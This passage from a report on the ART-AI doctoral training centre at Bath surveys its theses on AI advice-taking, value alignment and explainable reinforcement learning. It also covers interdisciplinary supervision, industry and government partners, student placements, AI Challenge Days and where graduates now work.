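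Tenn's question changed too. According to ART-AI's *Joshua Tenn*, the plan was to make people more open to advice from AI, because they tend to trust their own judgement too much. Tenn had a psychology degree. The supervisors were Janina Hoffmann from Psychology, Tom Haines from Computer Science, and Thomas Schultze-Gerlach at the University of Bamberg in Germany.

More openness isn't always better, because people can also follow bad advice. Tenn's thesis, *Improving AI-Supported Decision-Making using Calibration Techniques*, therefore studied calibration, which means relying on the AI more when it does better than you and less when it does worse. In two experiments, Tenn found that being well calibrated on average and being well calibrated from one case to the next were separate abilities, and that people had some ability to calibrate case by case. Three kinds of feedback improved neither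 their calibration nor their performance.

Tenn then simulated various rules for taking advice. Most would have helped, and rules that adjusted to each case did best. When Tenn gave people guidance based on some of these rules, two versions improved people's calibration from case to case, but their decisions were no better overall. This result is useful for companies, which might reasonably expect staff to make better decisions once they are taught when to trust an AI.

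McKinlay had a technical background, with two degrees in applied mathematics and four years of actuarial work. De Vos and Hoffmann supervised the project with Andreas Theodorou, so the supervision again combined computer science and psychology.

McKinlay worked on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems' decisions reflect human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, by McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, reviewed 172 papers to find a more precise definition of the term. McKinlay's thesis, *CAVA for Value Alignment* (2026), then dealt with the practical difficulty of checking how a language model has interpreted the statements about values it finds in a large number of policy documents.

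McKinlay divided the work between two programs. The first uses machine learning to extract values from a policy document. The second uses explicit rules to weigh arguments for and against an action, taking account of the situation and the people affected. Together they produce a decision with an explanation. The thesis describes this as the first complete system of its kind. Its most interesting finding is that people may not be able to explain the behaviour of the whole system even if they can follow the rules in the second program. An auditor who checked only those rules could miss a mistake made by the first program.

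Of the four, Beechey had the supervisors whose disciplines were, on paper, furthest apart, Şimşek and Carmel. The project was about reinforcement learning, which often produces a program whose actions nobody can explain. *How to Explain Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2024) used a method from game theory that divides the result of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the things the program observes, and the result might be the probability that it takes a particular action.

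In an invented example, a cleaning robot observes its distance from a wall and its battery level. The chance that it will turn is 20% if you know neither, 70% if you know only the distance, 30% if you know only the battery level, and 90% if you know both. The distance adds 50 percentage points if you learn it first and 60 if you learn it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 55. The battery level adds 10 or 20, which averages 15. The two Shapley values add up to 70 points, the difference between knowing neither and knowing both.

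Applying the same method to the program's performance and predictions as well gives three kinds of explanation. In simple tasks the explanations matched human intuition, and in complex ones they revealed things that were not obvious. The method requires a lot of calculation because twenty observations can be combined in over a million ways, so Beechey and colleagues trained further models to estimate the values. This is a solid technical contribution to transparency, but a social policy supervisor might be expected to ask whether a regulator or a member of the public could use such an explanation.

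### How often the disciplines were paired

All four students had at least one technical supervisor and one from psychology or the social sciences. The same is true of three more graduates, whose supervisors appear in ART-AI's *Elsa Zhong* and in University of Bath thesis records. The table leaves out Schultze-Gerlach and Theodorou, who aren't on the centre's staff list.

| Graduate | Computing or engineering | Psychology, social science or policy |
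|---|---|---|
| Andy Evans | Newnes (Mechanical Engineering) | Lauder (Education) |
| Joshua Tenn | Haines (Computer Science) | Hoffmann (Psychology) |
| Jack McKinlay | De Vos (Computer Science) | Hoffmann (Psychology) |
| Dan Beechey | Şimşek (Computer Science) | Carmel (social policy) |
| Elsa Zhong | O'Neill and Vinay Namboodiri (Computer Science) | Hoffmann (Psychology) |
| Joe Goodier | Neill Campbell (Computer Science) | Larkin (Institute for Policy Research) |
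| Damian Ziubroniewicz | Şimşek (Computer Science) | Iulia Cioroianu (Politics) and Nick Pearce (Institute for Policy Research) |

All seven had at least one non-technical supervisor. In three cases this was the same psychologist, Hoffmann. Zhong, the centre's first graduate, had a background in psychology and studied how people in mixed teams of humans and AI influence one another. In this research, people took information from AI about as readily as from other people, but felt more pressure to conform when their teammates were human. Giving an adviser a grand title made no significant difference, but giving one the power to punish did, whether the adviser was AI or human.

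Seven out of seven is impressive, but these graduates aren't a random sample. Most of them worked on how people use AI, or on making it fair or understandable, where a psychologist or policy expert has an obvious role. Of the other twelve, eleven had technical or health topics, such as delivery drones, naval sensors and artificial arms, and Catriona Gray's thesis was on AI governance.

Some pairings are between technical fields. ART-AI's *Anna Hoyle* lists three supervisors for a student who started in 2024 and works on stroke rehabilitation: a neurotechnologist, a computer scientist and an electronic engineer. Ben Rogers, one of the twelve, used neural networks to design materials. The University of Bath's *Items from UKRI CDT in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI* (2025) includes a dataset that Rogers produced with three colleagues, at least two of them mechanical engineers. Co-authors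 aren't necessarily supervisors, but this suggests a supervisory team from engineering. Such teams are probably more common among the twelve than in the table, though the titles alone aren't enough to count them.

If we judged by thesis titles, we would underestimate how often the centre crossed disciplines. Goodier's thesis is about using generative models to spot unusual images in malaria microscopy, but one of its two supervisors specialised in public policy. Ziubroniewicz's title mentions only algorithms and fairness, yet two of the three supervisors came from politics and policy.

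The names of supervisors can also mislead in the other direction, by making a thesis look more interdisciplinary than it is. Hoffmann co-wrote McKinlay's review and the paper that introduced the reasoning method (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *CAVA*), so psychology clearly had a part in that research. Beechey's website names only Şimşek as supervisor, and Carmel isn't a co-author of any of the papers listed there. Carmel may still have influenced the thesis through meetings and comments on drafts, and social scientists often don't co-author their students' papers. But the PhD rules in the handbook require candidates to show that they understand the social context of their research only "as appropriate to the subject of the thesis", so a student could have a social scientist on the team and still write an almost entirely technical thesis.

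## Work with companies and public bodies

Every full-time student at ART-AI works on an outside partner's problem in the AI Challenge, but going to work for a partner is optional. The centre already had more than 30 partners when the University of Bath announced it in February 2019. The university named four of them: the Church of England, Rolls-Royce, the digital engineering company CFMS, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain. The rest included a network of universities around the world.

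### What partners give and get

In *Become a Partner*, ART-AI asks organisations to propose research projects, take interns, offer short placements, run training or speak to students. A partner's problem can become a PhD project or a case for a class to work on. In return, a small firm gets research it doesn't have the staff to do, and a large one can explore an idea still too speculative to invest in.

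Some companies also hoped to find staff. BMT (2019), an engineering consultancy with a large maritime business, offered the centre its expertise in AI. Its head of technology, Simon Luck, wanted to expand the local pool of talent and BMT's "pipeline of AI capabilities". Civica, which supplies software to public bodies, offered internships of three to 12 months on problems related to the students' research, according to BusinessCloud's *Digital solutions firm to train AI university students* (2019). After it began recruiting students, the centre kept looking for partners and advertised for them in CAMERA's *ART-AI call for new partners and collaborators*.

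The longest recent list of the centre's partners is in the national directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities, under the entry *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI)*. In July 2026 it named 19 partners: nine universities or research institutes abroad, six companies (Rolls-Royce, PwC, Airbus, Thales, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research), the Church of England, the Office for National Statistics, the National Physical Laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute.

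The Financial Conduct Authority, BMT and Civica are all missing from the list, which is probably incomplete, since BMT took part in an ART-AI event as late as 2024. Being listed is also weak evidence that a partner is regularly involved. Still, some partners have clearly been active. A speaker from PwC gave a seminar on responsible AI, according to ART-AI's list of events. ART-AI's *News & Insights* reports a two-day event on AI, ethics and faith in November 2026 at Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London residence.

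### How many students went on placement

In the 2019 advert on the Association for Logic Programming's website, the centre told applicants that students would "experience different research environments on placement", which suggests that every student would do one. By 2022 placements were optional. ART-AI told applicants that it encouraged placements and that most students took them, for up to six months at a time and usually in the second or third year.

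The only firm count of students who have been on placement is for cohort 1. O'Neill wrote in ART-AI's introduction to the 2021–22 annual report that six of the cohort's nine students had done so. This is a good result, because they were then at the end of their third year and the pandemic had disrupted much of the period in which they would normally have gone.

The final figure may be higher, because Catriona Gray and Oscar Bryan, both from cohort 1, went on placements in spring 2023, during their fourth year. If neither had been on one before, the total would be eight. Neither O'Neill's introductions to the next three annual reports nor the centre's notice of the 2025–26 report includes a later count, so we don't know whether the larger cohorts that followed did as well as cohort 1.

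It also isn't clear what O'Neill counted, because students make research visits to universities, some of which are partners. Jack McKinlay spent two weeks at Umeå University, according to ART-AI's *Jack McKinlay at Umeå University, Sweden*, and Scott Wellington spent five months in Japan on a project about making synthetic voices anonymous. Brier Rigby Dames held a research post at an American veterinary college (ART-AI's *Brier Rigby Dames at Auburn University College of Veterinary Medicine*). Others have had a media fellowship or attended summer schools. These activities don't show a student how a company or a government department works, though they may well have helped with a thesis.

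### Four placements

Mafalda Ribeiro, from cohort 1, did a PhD on machine learning for neuromodulation, which means altering nerve activity, usually with electrical pulses. Ribeiro spent six months at The Technology Partnership, a company in Cambridge that develops technology for clients. Ribeiro's main project there was machine learning for devices with very little power, a common constraint on wearable and implanted medical devices. Ribeiro also worked on medical devices for the brain and heart, and on electronics for robots.

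The most useful part of the internship may have been learning about the regulation of medical devices, which Ribeiro hadn't been able to study during the PhD. In *Mafalda Ribeiro’s internship at The Technology Partnership*, Ribeiro described returning with a better sense of how the research fitted into the field, but didn't mention any change to the thesis.

Alice Parfett, from cohort 2, spent six months at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the census in England and Wales. The ONS was working out whether it could get the same information from records that health, education and other services already keep. Results from the 2021 census were just coming out, so the team could check its estimates against them. Parfett worked on the code that combined the records and helped start a project to predict population trends from them.

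Parfett also asked to shadow a team that was interviewing people about the ethnicity question. This was probably closer to the thesis than the main task was, because Parfett studies what history can teach us about the harm done by biometric systems that classify whole populations by race. *Alice Parfett's placement at the Office for National Statistics* lists lessons for the PhD in managing data, writing code that others can rerun, and the difficulty of counting a real population.

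Bryan's placement was the most directly connected to a thesis. In May 2023 Bryan went to NATO's marine research centre in Italy and worked with its researchers on uses of AI. Bryan's research was on detecting unexploded bombs and shells on the sea floor, a job for robots that can barely communicate with the surface. In *Oscar’s work placement at NATO’s Centre for Marine Research and Experimentation*, Bryan reported learning methods to use in the PhD and starting a joint project that would continue after the placement.

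Gray went to the Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, from March to May 2023. The government had just published a white paper on regulating AI, and had identified accountability across an AI system's life cycle as a subject needing more evidence. The problem is roughly who should answer for a system when different organisations build, sell and use it. Gray wrote an internal policy paper on this and designed an expert workshop with officials and Emma Carmel, Gray's lead supervisor. The workshop became part of the formal consultation on the white paper.

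ART-AI's *Cat Gray seconded as a policy advisor to the UK government's Office* (2023) has more about what the government gained than about Gray's thesis. According to the centre, officials said the work had helped shape their thinking on regulation. Outsiders can't easily check this because the work was an internal paper. But Gray sat in on team meetings and saw how officials make policy, which a researcher on AI governance would struggle to learn from published documents.

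The centre chose which accounts of placements to publish, and people seldom write about placements that went badly. The published accounts are therefore better evidence of what a placement can offer than of what a typical one was like.

### Optional or compulsory

Other doctoral programmes are stricter. Social science students in Wales whose funding from the Economic and Social Research Council began in or after October 2024 must complete a placement, according to the Welsh Graduate School for Social Sciences' *Research in Practice Placement Opportunity* (2026), which advertises one at the ONS. The Horizon CDT expects students to spend about three months with a partner, but the arrangement can be flexible. Borokini writes in *Delay is not Delilah* that the partner suggested splitting the placement in two, starting with a month of visits to its offices, because the research was at an early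 stage.

A compulsory placement would give every ART-AI student some experience of how an organisation outside the university makes decisions. Because placements are optional, the students who go are probably those who already have a suitable contact or an applied topic. A student who works on the theory of reinforcement learning can finish the PhD without ever having to explain a method to a regulator or a customer. This is a loss for a centre that wants its specialists to understand other perspectives.

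But a six-month placement takes up a sixth of the three years that Bath students have for research, unless the centre extends their funding. Bryan could spare the time because the placement served the research directly, whereas a student whose placement was unrelated to their research might spend months on a company's routine work. The centre would also have had to find suitable placements for up to 18 students in a single cohort.

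The optional system seems right for six-month placements. The case for compulsory placements of a month or two is stronger, particularly if students could divide up the time as Borokini did. Shorter placements would take up much less research time, and the students least likely to volunteer might learn the most from them.

### AI Challenge Days

The centre's yearly AI Challenge Day takes much less of a student's time. The 2026 event took place at a hotel in Bath on Monday 26 January. (The centre's report gives the year as 2025, but 26 January was a Sunday that year.) According to the programme in ART-AI's *AI Challenge Day 2026*, hosts spent an hour presenting their problems. Participants joined a table for 90 minutes before lunch, then stayed or moved to another for 90 minutes afterwards. Each group finished by presenting a summary to everyone. Participants could choose their topics, but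 the organisers tried to spread people across the tables.

ART-AI's *AI Challenge Day 2026* (2026) thanks the hosts of six tables:

| Host | Topic |
|---|---|
| Lena Chauhan (Rise IQ) | How to make AI education in schools accountable when technology companies supply much of it |
| Harish Tayyar Madabushi (Bath) and Steven Schockaert (Cardiff) | How to make AI models reason reliably, and how to use current ones responsibly |
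| Natasha Jhunjhunwala | An investment bank's interest in AI simulators that teach young people about money |
| Julian Padget (Bath) | What people want from teams of humans and AI |
| Joseph Marvin Imperial (student) | What happens to research, peer review and the value of a PhD as AI automates science |
| Miles Pemberton and James Proudfoot (students) | How AI could remove bottlenecks in scientific work, with a prototype built in the afternoon |

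The programme listed two more tables. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright was to host one on the future of legal services, and Adam Joinson of Bath was to host the other on AI literacy among vulnerable people. The centre doesn't thank either host in its report, so these tables probably didn't go ahead.

Few of these topics are thesis questions as they stand. The bank's is closer to a product brief. A student could narrow it by asking whether teenagers who used a simulator make better saving decisions, a month later, than those who read a leaflet. The project would need someone to build the simulator and a psychologist to design the experiment. It would also raise a question of accountability, because a bank that sells investments has an interest in what the simulator teaches. The thesis formulation report could include a small pilot.

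The late January timing suited this well, because first-year students had to settle on a topic in the following semester. But the centre's accounts of the days from 2023 to 2026 don't identify a thesis that began at one of them. In January 2023, the ONS brought a problem very close to Parfett's placement, but Parfett was already in the third year, so the thesis did not come from it. ART-AI's *AI Challenge Day 2023* describes the difficulty of linking public records over time. People who die abroad often stay in the data, which can then include residents aged 130. The ONS wanted to discuss whether AI could help, whether the law allowed it, and how to tell the public.

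Partners have become less prominent at these events. In 2024 ten outside organisations and Bath's own Tobacco Control Research Group hosted discussions. The outside hosts included BMT, Deloitte and the logistics company GXO, which wanted to forecast its clients' seasonal demand for warehouse space (ART-AI's *The AI Challenge Day 2024* (2024)). A year later students ran six of the eight tables, and the only outside hosts were the communications regulator Ofcom and a professor from the University of São Paulo.

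Some student hosts in 2025 already had a thesis and wanted help with it. Participants at Joshua Tenn's table, for example, tried to design better feedback for people who take advice from AI. Imperial invited participants to help write a position paper on AI and industry standards for a machine learning conference. One participant quoted in ART-AI's *A successful AI Challenge Day 2025* (2025) found the student-led format "more collaborative and relaxed than expected".

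The end of the UKRI grant may explain the change. The last grant-funded cohort entered in 2023 and had chosen its thesis questions by the end of 2024. After that, the centre had less reason to ask companies for new problems, and its older students had more to gain from presenting their work.

### Where graduates work

ART-AI has at least 19 graduates, and the jobs of three are on record. To mark Ada Lovelace Day, which celebrates women in science and technology, ART-AI (2025) asked these three women what they had done since their PhDs.

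Tory Frame, whose thesis was on sleep, is a senior director at the Competition and Markets Authority, the regulator that investigates mergers and unfair business practices. Frame's teams monitor advances in AI and help the authority use it. Frame worked on the government's plan for AI while waiting for feedback on the thesis. Earlier experience presumably mattered a lot too, since few people get such a senior job straight after a PhD.

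Ribeiro, a research scientist at the AI company InstaDeep, develops models for analysing tissue samples and designing RNA. Elsa Zhong, an assistant professor at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China, has led the drafting of the university's framework for governing AI. Zhong credits ART-AI with teaching "how to connect technology with ethics and society".

The three went to work for a regulator, a company and a university, the spread the centre had hoped for. None of these employers is among the partners named above, so there is no sign yet of the pipeline BMT wanted, though three people are too few to judge by. O'Neill wrote in ART-AI's introduction to the 2024–25 annual report that graduates had successful careers in industry and academia, but gave no numbers.

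By autumn 2025, 42% of graduates from Edinburgh's centre for biomedical AI, which recruited over the same five years, were in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare, according to AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations*. Those percentages could describe as few as 19 people, so ART-AI now has enough graduates to publish a similar breakdown.
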